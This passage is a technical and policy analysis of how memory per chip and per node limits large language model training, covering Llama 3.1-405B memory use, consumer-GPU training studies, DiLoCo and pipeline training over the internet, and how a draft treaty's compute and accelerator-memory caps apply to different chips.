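Meta's chips together had 200 times as much memory as the model state requires, but they weren't mostly empty. Each replica occupied 8 × 16 = 128 chips, so each chip held about 3.2 billion parameters. The 16-bit weights took up 6.3 GB per chip, while the optimizer's values took up only 0.3 GB because they were divided among 128 replicas.

Activations needed much more space. For one sequence of 8,192 tokens, the formula from Korthikanti and colleagues gives about 4.6 GB per layer, or 0.57 GB per chip if 8-way parallelism divides all of it. A chip in the first stage had about eight layers and may have had to store up to 16 sequences at once, or roughly 70 GB in total. This estimate is rough because Llama's layers differ slightly from those in the formula, but it suggests that the chip's 80 GB of memory was almost full. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also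 describes freeing memory as early as possible, which allowed Meta to train on sequences of this length without recomputing activations.

On chips with 40 GB but otherwise identical, about half of these activations would have to go. Meta could have done this in several ways:

- Recomputing the activations in about 60% of the layers would add some 20% to the arithmetic. Recomputing all of them would add 33% and leave plenty of memory free.
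- Splitting each sequence across several chips (context parallelism) would divide the activations among them. Meta did this 16 ways in a later phase, when it trained on sequences of 131,072 tokens. Speed fell from 400 to 380 TFLOP/s per chip, though the longer sequences mean that this isn't a clean comparison.
- Discarding the weights after the forward pass, as in ZeRO stage 3, would free a few more gigabytes. Meta chose to keep them, which avoided an extra round of communication.

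With half the memory per chip, Meta would have needed about 17,250 chips to finish in the same 67 days if training slowed as little as it did in the long-sequence phase, and about 21,850 with full recomputation. That is 5% to 33% more chips, far short of double. Nobody has tested this on a model of that size, and the actual slowdown would depend on the network.

### Cheap cards with little memory

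The best measurements of training with little memory come from gaming cards. *MEPipe* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 64 NVIDIA RTX 4090s with 32 A100s. The 4090s have 24 GB each and lack the fast NVLink connections of data-centre chips, while the A100s have 80 GB each. Both clusters trained Llama 2 models on batches of 128 sequences of 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Time per step, 64 RTX 4090s | Time per step, 32 A100s |
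|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 3.17 s | 3.22 s |
| 13 billion parameters | 5.85 s | 6.13 s |
| 34 billion parameters | 17.04 s | 16.17 s |

As a group, the gaming cards were about as fast, with 40% less total memory (1,536 GB against 2,560 GB). Sun and colleagues needed twice as many of them, which they attribute mainly to slower arithmetic rather than limited memory. To keep training accurate, they had the cards add up results in 32-bit precision, which slows down an RTX 4090.

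Fitting the models in memory also required changing the pipeline. The new method cuts each sequence into slices, which pass through the stages one after another, and it starts the backward pass earlier. With four slices per sequence, peak activation memory fell by more than 70%. The smaller pieces reduced efficiency slightly, and with eight slices the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model ran 12.6% slower. For the largest model, each card had only about 5 GB left for activations. Three of the four older pipeline methods in the comparison ran out of memory, and the fourth, which had to use recomputation, took 22% longer than the new method.

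A server with eight RTX 4090s cost about $30,000 at the time, and one with eight A100s about $150,000. The gaming cluster therefore cost $240,000 and the A100 cluster $600,000, which makes the cheaper cards 2.5 times as cost-effective. But two RTX 4090s draw up to 900 watts, while the A100 they replace draws 400. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, Sun and colleagues calculate that the extra electricity would take 24 years to cancel out the lower purchase price. They counted only electricity, but more cards also need more space and cooling. The experiment was also limited to 64 gaming cards, and they imitated clusters of up to 2,048 by reducing the batch size.

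Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe*, compared training on single servers with eight cards each. One server had RTX 4090 gaming cards and the other had A800s, which are data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory. On models from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, RoundPipe on the 4090s reached at least 76% of the speed of existing software on the A800s. The 4090 server cost $2.32 an hour to rent and the A800 server $8.16, so even at 76% of the speed, training on a given number of tokens cost less than 40% as much on the 4090s.

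The comparison somewhat favours the gaming cards, because the new software also made the A800s up to 47% faster. Luo and colleagues were fine-tuning existing models, which takes much less compute than training from scratch, and for the largest model they updated only a small set of added weights. They kept the model state in host memory and moved parts of it to the cards as needed. The 32-billion-parameter model required at least 650 GB of host memory, while the eight cards had 192 GB in total.

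Both studies show that training does not always cost more on chips with less memory. Data-centre chips are expensive partly because of their large memory and fast links, so a developer who can manage without these can buy more computing power for the same money. Neither study shows that gaming cards would be cheaper for a frontier model, which would need tens of thousands of them and far more communication between servers.

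### Where finer splitting stops working

Splitting a model into smaller pieces eventually leaves each chip with too little work between transfers. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to move one byte in or out of its memory. Large matrices keep the chip busy because it uses each number many times. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that when square matrices have fewer than about 900 rows and columns, the processor is idle for part of the time while data moves in or out of its memory. The largest matrices in Llama 3.1-405B measure 16,384 by 53,248, and even after 8-way splitting, each chip did roughly ten times as much arithmetic per byte as an H100 needs to stay busy.

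The network between servers sets a stricter limit on splitting matrices. For servers with eight H100s, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that each server should hold a block of at least about 26,400 by 26,400 weights. With smaller blocks, exchanging partial results takes longer than the arithmetic. Llama's largest matrices are not much bigger than that, so Meta could not split them much across servers without losing speed.

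Batch size limits how many replicas a developer can use. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the gradient, but beyond a certain size the extra accuracy hardly improves the update, so the extra compute is mostly wasted. If developers keep the batch fixed, each replica gets less work as they add chips. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips, each replica's share fell from 32 sequences to 16 and utilization fell from 43% to 41%, so doubling the chips made training only 86% faster. Less memory per chip eases this problem because each replica takes up more chips, leaving fewer replicas to share the batch.

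Some computations also have to happen in order, however many chips are available. Each layer depends on the output of the one before, and each update uses the weights from the last. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a delay of 9 microseconds for every matrix multiplication, including communication. With their formula, the delays across the roughly 930,000 updates in a run like Meta's add up to about 70 minutes, negligible in a run of 67 days. But larger models need more updates, unless the batch size grows as fast as the training data, so each update has to take less time for the run to finish on schedule.

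Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combine these limits to estimate that utilization starts to fall substantially above about 10^28 FLOP for a three-month run, about 260 times the compute of Llama 3.1-405B. Above about 10^31 FLOP, a three-month run would be impossible with 2024 technology. They caution that these estimates could be off by one or two orders of magnitude. Their analysis assumes that chips in large clusters have plenty of memory, and it uses a pipeline schedule that eliminates idle time by using about twice as much memory as interleaving. With low-memory chips, utilization would probably start to fall at a smaller scale.

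## Why memory per node matters more when nodes are joined by slow links

A chip in a data centre can fetch a missing part of the model almost at once, but the same fetch can take hours over an internet connection. Most projects that train models over the internet therefore keep a full replica at every node, so the memory of one node limits how large the model can be. A few projects have split replicas across nodes instead, but so far only with models much smaller than a single 1,280 GB node could hold.

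### Why ordinary sharding fails

The model state of Llama 3.1-405B needs at least six capped nodes. With ZeRO stage 3, each node would store a sixth of the weights and fetch the other 675 GB twice, once during the forward pass and once during the backward pass. At 200 megabits per second, the two transfers would take 15 hours. If the six nodes contain 96 H100s, the GPUs would need about 18 minutes to process a batch of the size Meta used, so they would be idle 98% of the time.

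The other standard methods have similar problems. Data parallelism requires every replica to exchange gradients after each step. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calculates the effect on DeepSeek-V3 in its review *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At 60 megabits per second, a typical consumer upload speed, each update would take about eight days and the whole run 5,000 years. Tensor parallelism is even less suitable, because the chips exchange results in every layer. A message between data-centre chips arrives within microseconds, while a round trip over the internet takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

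Pipeline parallelism sends the least data, but still too much for slow links. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model that Pluralis Research, a company specializing in training over the internet, split into stages. For one sequence of 4,096 tokens, each stage would have to send the next one 671 megabits, which would take more than three seconds at 200 megabits per second. Standard training software is also built for a fixed set of machines, so if one disconnects, the whole run stops and has to restart from a checkpoint.

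### How DiLoCo reduces communication

DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets replicas train separately for most of the time. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe the procedure for M replicas:

1. All replicas start a round with the same weights, θ.
2. Each replica takes H ordinary training steps on its own data and ends with different weights, θ₁ to θ_M.
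3. Each replica computes how far its weights have moved, and the replicas average these differences:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta - \theta_m)$$

4. A second optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates θ. It has momentum, so it moves further in directions on which successive rounds agree.
5. Every replica receives the new θ and begins the next round.

The replicas communicate once every H steps instead of after every step. Charles and colleagues used H = 30 in most experiments. According to Epoch AI, the original DiLoCo experiments used values of H up to 500 with only a small loss of quality.

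Charles and colleagues also simulated the bandwidth needed to train Llama 3.1-405B at several sites. For the chips to spend half their time computing, ordinary data parallelism needs 126.5 gigabits per second between sites, while DiLoCo needs 2 with H = 100 and 0.7 with H = 300. For the chips to spend 95% of their time computing, DiLoCo needs 13.3 gigabits per second even with H = 300.

Later variants reduce the amount of data in each exchange. Streaming DiLoCo synchronizes different parts of the model at different times while training continues, and it sends 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates the combined saving at a factor of 100 over ordinary data parallelism. SparseLoCo goes further by sending only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each replica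 adds the changes it did not send to a running total, called the error-feedback buffer, and sends them in later rounds if they become large enough.

None of these variants reduces the memory a replica needs. Every node still stores all the weights, gradients and optimizer values, and SparseLoCo adds one more number per parameter for the error-feedback buffer. Better compression therefore makes slow links less of an obstacle but does not change the limit on model size.

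### What a limit on model size costs

Since training on 20 tokens per parameter takes 120N² FLOP, the compute-optimal model size is

$$N_{\text{opt}} = \sqrt{\frac{C}{120}}$$

This gives an optimal model size of 91 billion parameters for 10^24 FLOP, 290 billion for 10^25 and 910 billion for 10^26. A network whose nodes can each hold only 91 billion parameters can still use 10^25 FLOP, but it has to overtrain, which means training the model on more data than is optimal for its size. Overtraining multiplies the optimal 20 tokens per parameter by (N_opt/N)², which for a 91-billion-parameter model is 10 at 10^25 FLOP and 100 at 10^26.

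Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that shows how much quality this costs:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss after training. E is the loss that no model can eliminate, the second term is the loss from limited model size, and the third is the loss from limited data. Overtraining reduces only the third term. Once that term is small, further training has little effect because the second term stays the same.

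*Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed much of the original data from a figure and refitted the formula, obtaining E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The table applies these values to a dense model with 91 billion parameters. The last column converts the model's loss into quality-adjusted compute, the compute an efficient, centralized run would need to reach the same quality.

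| Training compute (FLOP) | Compute-optimal size | Loss at that size | Tokens for a 91-billion-parameter model | Its loss | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.960 | 1.8 trillion | 1.960 | 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 290 billion | 1.912 | 18 trillion | 1.921 | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 910 billion | 1.880 | 183 trillion | 1.904 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

At 10^25 FLOP, the limit on model size wastes 40% of the compute, and at 10^26 it wastes 84%. Even with unlimited data, the 91-billion-parameter model could only match a compute-optimal run of about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the amount used to train Llama 3.1-405B.

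These results depend heavily on the fitted values. With the values Hoffmann and colleagues originally published (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), the 91-billion-parameter model would end up slightly better at 10^25 FLOP than the 290-billion-parameter one, and overtraining would waste only about 19% of the compute at 10^26 FLOP. The newer values are more credible because Besiroglu and colleagues showed that the original ones fit the data poorly and contradict the other two methods in Hoffmann's paper, which support about 20 tokens per parameter. But both sets of values come from models with at most about 16 billion parameters, so applying them to models with hundreds of billions is a long extrapolation.

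Part of the "waste" has a practical benefit, because a 91-billion-parameter model costs less than a third as much to run as one with 290 billion. Developers who expect many users often overtrain for this reason. Llama 3.1-405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, and small models are trained on far more. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, with 36 trillion training tokens, or about 21,000 per parameter. The 183 trillion tokens in the last row of the table would be about five times as many as Alibaba used.

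DiLoCo seems to work well even when models are overtrained. Charles and colleagues trained models of up to 2.4 billion parameters on 4 and 16 times the optimal number of tokens, and DiLoCo with up to four replicas performed about as well as ordinary data parallelism.

### The cost of more replicas

The number of nodes that each hold a full replica can't grow without limit, because training with DiLoCo becomes less compute-efficient as the number of replicas grows. The replicas diverge between exchanges, so averaging their changes gives a less useful update than one replica would have computed from all the data.

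Charles and colleagues measured this with one to eight replicas. Compared with ordinary data parallelism, eight replicas raised the loss by 3.9% for a model with 35 million parameters, but by only 1.1% for one with 2.4 billion. Two replicas did slightly better than data parallelism at 2.4 billion parameters and above. Charles and colleagues summarized the results in a formula:

$$L \approx 19.2 \times N^{-0.0985} \times M^{0.0116}$$

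Since compute-optimal training takes compute proportional to N², a developer can offset the effect of M replicas by multiplying compute by M^(2 × 0.0116/0.0985), or about M^0.24. Going from one replica to eight then takes about 1.6 times the compute. Epoch AI reads the same paper as showing a factor of 1.5 and extrapolates to a factor of 6 for 10,000 nodes, where the formula would give almost 9.

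For large models, the formula may overstate the loss because it applies the same percentage to every model size. The 1.1% loss measured at 2.4 billion parameters corresponds to about 25% more compute, and the 3.9% at 35 million to more than twice as much. It is unclear whether the loss keeps shrinking as models grow. With four replicas, it fell from 2.0% for the smallest model to 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters, but was 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. Charles and colleagues chose the training settings for the two largest models by extrapolation, which may have reduced quality somewhat. They tested at most eight replicas, so any figure for thousands of nodes is little more than a guess.

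Memory per node also affects how much compute training takes. If four nodes share each replica, a network of 100 nodes has 25 replicas instead of 100. By Epoch AI's extrapolation, this would save about a quarter of the compute needed for a given quality, not counting the overhead of splitting each replica across nodes.

### Splitting one replica across several nodes

The most practical way to split a replica over slow links is pipeline parallelism. SWARM, a method that Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023, relies on this becoming easier as models grow. Doubling the width of a layer (the number of values that represent each token) doubles the data that one stage sends to the next but quadruples the arithmetic, since the weight matrices grow in both directions. The chips so have twice as long to send each value. Ryabinin and colleagues named this the square-cube law. *ResBM* (2026) states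 it as computation growing with n³ and communication with n², where n is the width, while Epoch AI gives n² and n. In both versions, the ratio of computation to communication grows in proportion to n.

For the models trained so far, developers also need to compress the activations that pass between stages, which is harder than compressing the updates in DiLoCo. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) explains that replicas compute their gradients independently, so compression errors can partly cancel when the replicas average those gradients. An error in an activation goes straight into the next layer and affects everything after it.

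Pluralis avoids such errors by changing the model. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum that passes through the whole network. Pluralis restricts the weight matrices so that all these additions lie in one small subspace. A stage then needs to send only the coordinates within that subspace, from which the next stage can reconstruct the full activations exactly. In the 8.6-billion-parameter model, this reduces the number of values sent per token from 5,120 to about 51. The restriction could still make the model less capable, so its effect on quality has to be measured experimentally.

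Pluralis has tested this in two public runs. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* describes the first, in which volunteers trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 36 billion tokens over connections as slow as 80 megabits per second. Compression shortened each transfer from about 5 seconds to 0.05. The loss stayed close to that of a centralized run, but 36 billion tokens is only about five per parameter, too few to show much about a fully trained model. The network was also unreliable, and some nodes managed to average their updates with only 10% of the others in their stage.

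The second run, Pluralis-8B, is a better test. Over 40 days, 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer GPUs, trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. Pluralis divided the model into seven stages and gave each node one. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model state is 138 GB, or roughly 20 GB per stage, which would fit on a gaming card with 24 GB. Pluralis set the minimum connection speed at 200 megabits per second because simulated nodes at 50 and 100 failed more often when averaging weights. To reduce the traffic from averaging, nodes in the same stage averaged only a small fraction of their weights at a time, while they continued training.

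Avraham and colleagues report that the final loss was close to that of a centralized run. The network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a group of H100s in one place, so it needed about 1.6 times the computing power to match their speed. It handled about 170,000 tokens per second, as many as 22 H100s would at the rate Meta sustained with Llama 3.1-405B. Pluralis, rather than volunteers, ran some of the nodes. In the tests of its design, these nodes had faster connections and did the averaging for the others.

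If the figure of 63% also held for much larger models, splitting a replica would lose about as much efficiency as overtraining a 91-billion-parameter model at 10^25 FLOP, and far less than overtraining it at 10^26. Nobody has tested this, because the largest model in these runs has about a tenth of the parameters that fit on one capped node. Some of the lost efficiency comes from slow or unreliable volunteers, which an operator with uniform hardware would avoid. Wider layers would also reduce the loss. But Avraham and colleagues point out that memory limits the number of layers in a stage, so a larger model also needs more stages, and each one adds transfers and delays.

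DiLoCo and pipeline parallelism can be combined. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which well-equipped participants each hold a full replica, while groups of participants with less memory split one among themselves and compress the activations they exchange.

### Training only some experts on each node

Zhang and colleagues developed SPES, another way to save memory when training mixture-of-experts models. Each node stores the weights of the whole model but trains only the shared layers and its own subset of experts, so it needs gradients and optimizer values only for those parts. After a number of steps, the nodes exchange what they have trained. Unlike nodes in a pipeline, they don't have to exchange anything during a step, because each has every expert it needs to process its own data.

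Zhang and colleagues count four stored numbers per parameter in DiLoCo: the weight, the gradient and Adam's two averages. In SPES, experts that a node doesn't train need only the first. If S is the number of shared parameters, X the number in all the experts and x the number in the experts that one node trains, the memory per node falls

$$\text{from } 4(S + X) \text{ to } 4S + X + 3x$$

For a model with 2 billion parameters and 16 experts, spread over 16 nodes with one 48 GB GPU each, memory per node fell from 55 GB to 35 GB. DiLoCo would not have fitted on these GPUs. By this count, the saving can't exceed a factor of four, however many nodes take part, because every node must still hold all the weights.

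The drawback is that experts learn more slowly. When the router sends a token to an expert that the node isn't training, that expert learns nothing from it. Zhang and colleagues partly make up for this by periodically blending similar experts early in training. In a test with 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, SPES averaged 51.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 50.5 for DiLoCo and 49.7 for centralized training. These differences are small and suggest that SPES did no visible harm at this size.

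Zhang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four nodes with eight GPUs each. SPES ran at 97% of the speed of centralized training, and each node uploaded 9.8 GB per round instead of 28.6 GB. The abstract describes training "over internet connections", but the experiments used Ethernet at 13 to 17 gigabits per second, much faster than the connections in the Pluralis runs. At 200 megabits per second, uploading 9.8 GB would take six and a half minutes.

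### The largest runs so far

The largest model that anyone has openly trained over the internet is probably Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, March 2026). It has 72 billion parameters and was trained with SparseLoCo on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, but each participant needed at least eight NVIDIA B200s to hold a full replica. Each round combined updates from at most 20 participants (16.9 on average). At 16 bytes per parameter, the model state takes up 1,152 GB, so Covenant-72B is close to the largest dense model that a 1,280 GB node could train without more compact number formats.

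Lidin and colleagues report that participants trained for 20 minutes per round and then spent 70 seconds communicating, so the GPUs were in use 94.5% of the time. They give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These figures are hard to reconcile. With 146-fold compression, one update is about 2 GB, so downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes, and the GPUs would be in use about two-thirds of the time. The limits may have applied to each GPU rather than to each participant, which would explain the difference.

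The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5% for LLM360 K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained in a single cluster. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, below LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3% and K2's 82.9%. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, so matching it is a modest achievement by 2026 standards. Lidin and colleagues note that the models differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of slow links. The final training phase on selected data, about a quarter of it instructions, may also have raised the model's scores. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) gives an earlier MMLU score of 61.1% for a 72-billion-parameter model trained with SparseLoCo on about a trillion tokens.

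Earlier projects did much worse. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained with DiLoCo, scored 32.7% on MMLU, below the 41.7% of the smaller LLaMA-2-7B. The 40-billion-parameter Consilience scored 24.2%, no better than guessing among four answers.

The table compares the main runs. Compute is 6ND with active parameters only, and the last column combines different measures of efficiency.

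| Run | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | What one node holds | Connection speed | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Full replica | Internet, speed varies | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Full replica | 500 Mbit/s down, 110 up | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis, first run | 7.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | One pipeline stage | From 80 Mbit/s | Not reported |
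| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | One of seven stages | From 200 Mbit/s | 63% of the tokens per unit of computing power |
| SPES, 7-billion model | 7.3 billion (1.6 active) | 4.8 × 10^21 | All weights, a quarter of the experts in training | 13 Gbit/s | 97% of centralized speed |

Pluralis-8B, from July 2026, is the most recent of these runs, but it used only about a twentieth of the compute of Covenant-72B. All of them are below the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP for new training runs.

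Epoch AI finished its review in December 2025, before the Covenant-72B results came out. It estimated that the largest training runs over the internet up to then had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as Grok 4. The compute of internet runs had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts they will do so that soon. It considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but doesn't expect such projects to gather enough hardware this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, enough for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

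That forecast is about projects that pool hardware from many owners. It is less reassuring about a government or company that buys its own chips, because such a buyer wouldn't have to recruit volunteers. Epoch AI concludes that internet training limits the size of the models that regulators' rules can reach if they rely on finding large data centres.

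## Which machines a cap covers and what memory it counts

The amended treaty definition has two limits, and the type of chip determines which one an owner reaches first. The memory limit cuts the permitted number of some widely used chips to a third or less, but doesn't change the number for others. Its effect also depends on what counts as accelerator memory, which the treaty text mostly doesn't define, and large training systems can store most of a model outside the accelerators.

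### How many chips fit in an unregistered node

If all chips at a site are identical, the largest number that an owner can keep there without registering is

$$\text{chips} = \min\left(\left\lfloor\frac{15{,}840}{r}\right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor\frac{1{,}280}{m}\right\rfloor\right)$$

where r is the chip's 16-bit rate in TFLOP/s and m is its memory in GB. The brackets mean rounding down. Since 1,280 GB divided by 16 H100-equivalents is 80 GB, the memory limit matters only for chips with more than 80 GB per H100-equivalent. An A100 has as much memory as an H100 but less than a third of its computing rate, which gives it 254 GB per H100-equivalent.

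| Chip | Memory (GB) | 16-bit rate (TFLOP/s) | GB per H100-equivalent | Chips under the compute limit | Chips under both limits | Increase in nodes for the same computing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 96 | 148 | 642 | 107 | 13 | 8.2× |
| NVIDIA A100 | 80 | 312 | 254 | 50 | 16 | 3.1× |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 | 600 | 211 | 26 | 10 | 2.6× |
| Google TPU v5p | 95 | 459 | 205 | 34 | 13 | 2.6× |
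| AMD MI300X | 192 | 1,307 | 145 | 12 | 6 | 2.0× |
| NVIDIA GH200 | 144 | 990 | 144 | 16 | 8 | 2.0× |
| Google TPU v4 | 32 | 275 | 115 | 57 | 40 | 1.4× |
| NVIDIA GB200 (per GPU) | 192 | 2,250 | 84 | 7 | 6 | 1.2× |
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 | 990 | 80 | 16 | 16 | 1× |
| Google TPU v6e | 32 | 918 | 35 | 17 | 17 | 1× |

Most of these specifications come from the hardware lists in Rahman's paper, and those for the MI300X come from AMD's data sheet. Rahman doesn't list the H20, which NVIDIA slowed down for the Chinese market to comply with export controls. The H20 has a low computing rate but a lot of memory, so the cap affects it more than any other chip in the table. Under the original definition, an owner could have kept 107 H20s at one site without registering. Together they have 10,272 GB of memory, more than the 6,480 GB of model state that Llama 3.1-405B needs in training. The fifty A100s that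 motivated the amendment have 4,000 GB.

The last column assumes that the owner keeps using the same type of chip. Someone who can get H100s instead of A100s doesn't need more nodes to reach the same computing rate. At Rahman's prices, fifty A100s cost $350,000, and sixteen H100s, which are almost as fast in total, cost $400,000. The switch costs little, but it cuts memory per node from 4,000 GB to 1,280 GB. The number of extra nodes needed to make up for the lost memory depends on the model, so the table leaves out Rahman's factor of five, which was calculated for equal model quality.

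The speeds of Huawei's chips are uncertain. Rahman uses 600 TFLOP/s for the Ascend 910C, so the compute limit allows 26 chips. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 378.9 TFLOP/s for each of the chip's two dies, or 758 in total, which lowers the limit to 20 chips. For the older 910B, *Ascend to Science* gives 295 TFLOP/s, Rahman's list implies 320, and *MindVL* (2025) gives 376 and 400 for two versions of the chip. The compute limit allows between 39 and 53 of these chips, depending on which figure is right. Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for the 910B, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026).

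The memory limit avoids this problem because these sources agree that a 910B has 64 GB and a 910C has 128 GB. It allows twenty 910Bs or ten 910Cs, whichever estimate of the computing rate is correct.

### Lawful machines that would have to register

A single server can exceed the memory limit. AMD sells the MI300X on a board of eight, with 1,536 GB of memory in total. The board's computing rate is about 10.6 H100-equivalents, a third below the compute limit, but its memory is 20% above the new memory limit. Its owner would have to register it or use only six of the eight chips. Amazon's servers with 16 Trainium2 chips also exceed the memory limit, with 1.5 TB of HBM, but have only about two-thirds of the permitted computing rate.

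Small groups of older servers are probably a more common case. Two servers with eight A100s each together have exactly 1,280 GB, so they remain exempt. A third brings the total to 1,920 GB, which is over the cap, even though the 24 chips together are no faster than eight H100s. A single server with eight H200s, at 141 GB per chip, is exempt, but two together are not.

The amendment also lowers the cost of the smallest group of chips that must be registered, which the drafters had set high enough to spare hobbyists. Under the original definition, an owner of A100s had to register on reaching 51 chips, which cost $357,000 at Rahman's prices. The memory limit reduces this to 17 chips, which cost $119,000. Few hobbyists would spend even that much, but many university departments and small companies could.

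Rahman describes the burden on lawful owners as minimal, arguing that workstations with four to eight GPUs, DGX-class servers with 640 GB, cloud instances and rendering farms "all fall well below the threshold". This is true of servers with eight A100s or H100s, but the MI300X and Trainium2 servers are exceptions. The treaty also counts all chips at a site together, so a cloud instance in a large data centre belongs to a cluster that would need registration with or without the amendment.

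The newest NVIDIA servers don't add to the burden either. Eight B200s run at roughly 18,000 TFLOP/s, which already exceeds the compute limit. (Every participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight B200s, so each of them would have had a covered chip cluster even under the original definition.)

Rahman's next sentence understates the burden. He writes that only clusters with 4,000 GB of HBM or more would need to register, "usually 17 or more specialized AI chips", but seventeen 80 GB chips have only 1,360 GB. The 4,000 GB figure is almost certainly a mistake, because the rest of the paper and the treaty text use 1,280 GB. It may be left over from the example of fifty A100s, which have exactly that much. A 4,000 GB threshold would defeat the amendment's purpose, since an owner could still keep 49 A100s without registering. Seventeen chips is correct for the A100, but the threshold is seven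 for the MI300X, nine for the 144 GB GH200 and fourteen for the H20.

Besides registration, the draft requires governments to move covered clusters into declared facilities open to inspection, so a laboratory with three A100 servers in its basement might have to use them remotely. Rahman doesn't estimate how many owners this would affect. "Minimal" seems fair for individuals, who rarely own this much hardware, and for large companies, whose clusters exceed the compute limit anyway. It is harder to defend for research groups that own a few older servers.

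### Which memory is accelerator memory

The treaty's amended definition refers to "accelerator memory", but MIRI's explanation of the change refers to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). For an H100 the two are the same, since the 1,280 GB in the definition equals the HBM of sixteen H100s. This implies that neither the small caches on the chip nor the server's host memory counts. What counts for chips with a different design remains unclear.

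Graphics cards are the most important case. They use GDDR, a cheaper type of memory that sits on the circuit board around the chip instead of in stacks beside it. Rahman mentions rendering farms as exempt because they use GDDR, so he seems to have intended a limit on HBM only. An HBM-only limit would leave a gap as large as the one he wanted to close. NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card, has 48 GB of GDDR and runs at 154.8 TFLOP/s. The compute limit allows 102 of them, which together have 4,896 GB, more than the fifty A100s. Counting GDDR would reduce the number allowed from 102 to 26 for the A6000, and from 111 to 53 for the RTX 3090, a gaming card with 24 GB.

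Training on graphics cards is less convenient because the links between them are slow, but experiments with gaming cards by Sun and colleagues, and by Luo and colleagues, showed that suitable software can make up for much of this. An HBM-only limit would therefore not cover some hardware that works for training. If the limit also counted GDDR, a rendering farm with 27 A6000s would have to register, even if it had never trained a model. The literal wording, "accelerator memory", covers GDDR and seems the better choice if the aim is to limit model size.

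Some accelerators share their memory with a general-purpose processor. AMD's MI300A combines 24 processor cores and a GPU in one package, and they share 128 GB of HBM (ASBIS's *AMD Delivers Leadership Portfolio of Data Center AI Solutions*). This memory would count on either reading, because it is HBM and the GPU can use all of it. The number of chips allowed would fall from 16 to 10.

NVIDIA's GH200 is harder to count. Its GPU has 96 or 144 GB of HBM, and the processor in the same package has up to 480 GB of ordinary memory, which the GPU can reach at 900 GB/s. If only HBM counts, an owner can have eight of the 144 GB version. If all the memory in the package counts, each has up to 624 GB, and an owner can have only two at that size. Ordinary laptops share one pool of memory between the processor and a built-in graphics chip. Counting all shared memory could put an office with 81 laptops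 of 16 GB each over 1,280 GB, unless the treaty's definition of an AI chip excludes them.

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 blurs the distinction further. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how it links 384 Ascend chips and 192 general-purpose processors through a single network, which lets any chip use the memory of any other. Reaching memory in another server reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay. The system also pools the processors' ordinary memory, so it is not tied to a particular accelerator. The cap clearly covers CloudMatrix384 itself, which has 49,152 GB of HBM and about 15 times the permitted computing rate. But a much smaller system with the same design could stay within the limits on chips and still have access to a large pool of ordinary memory.

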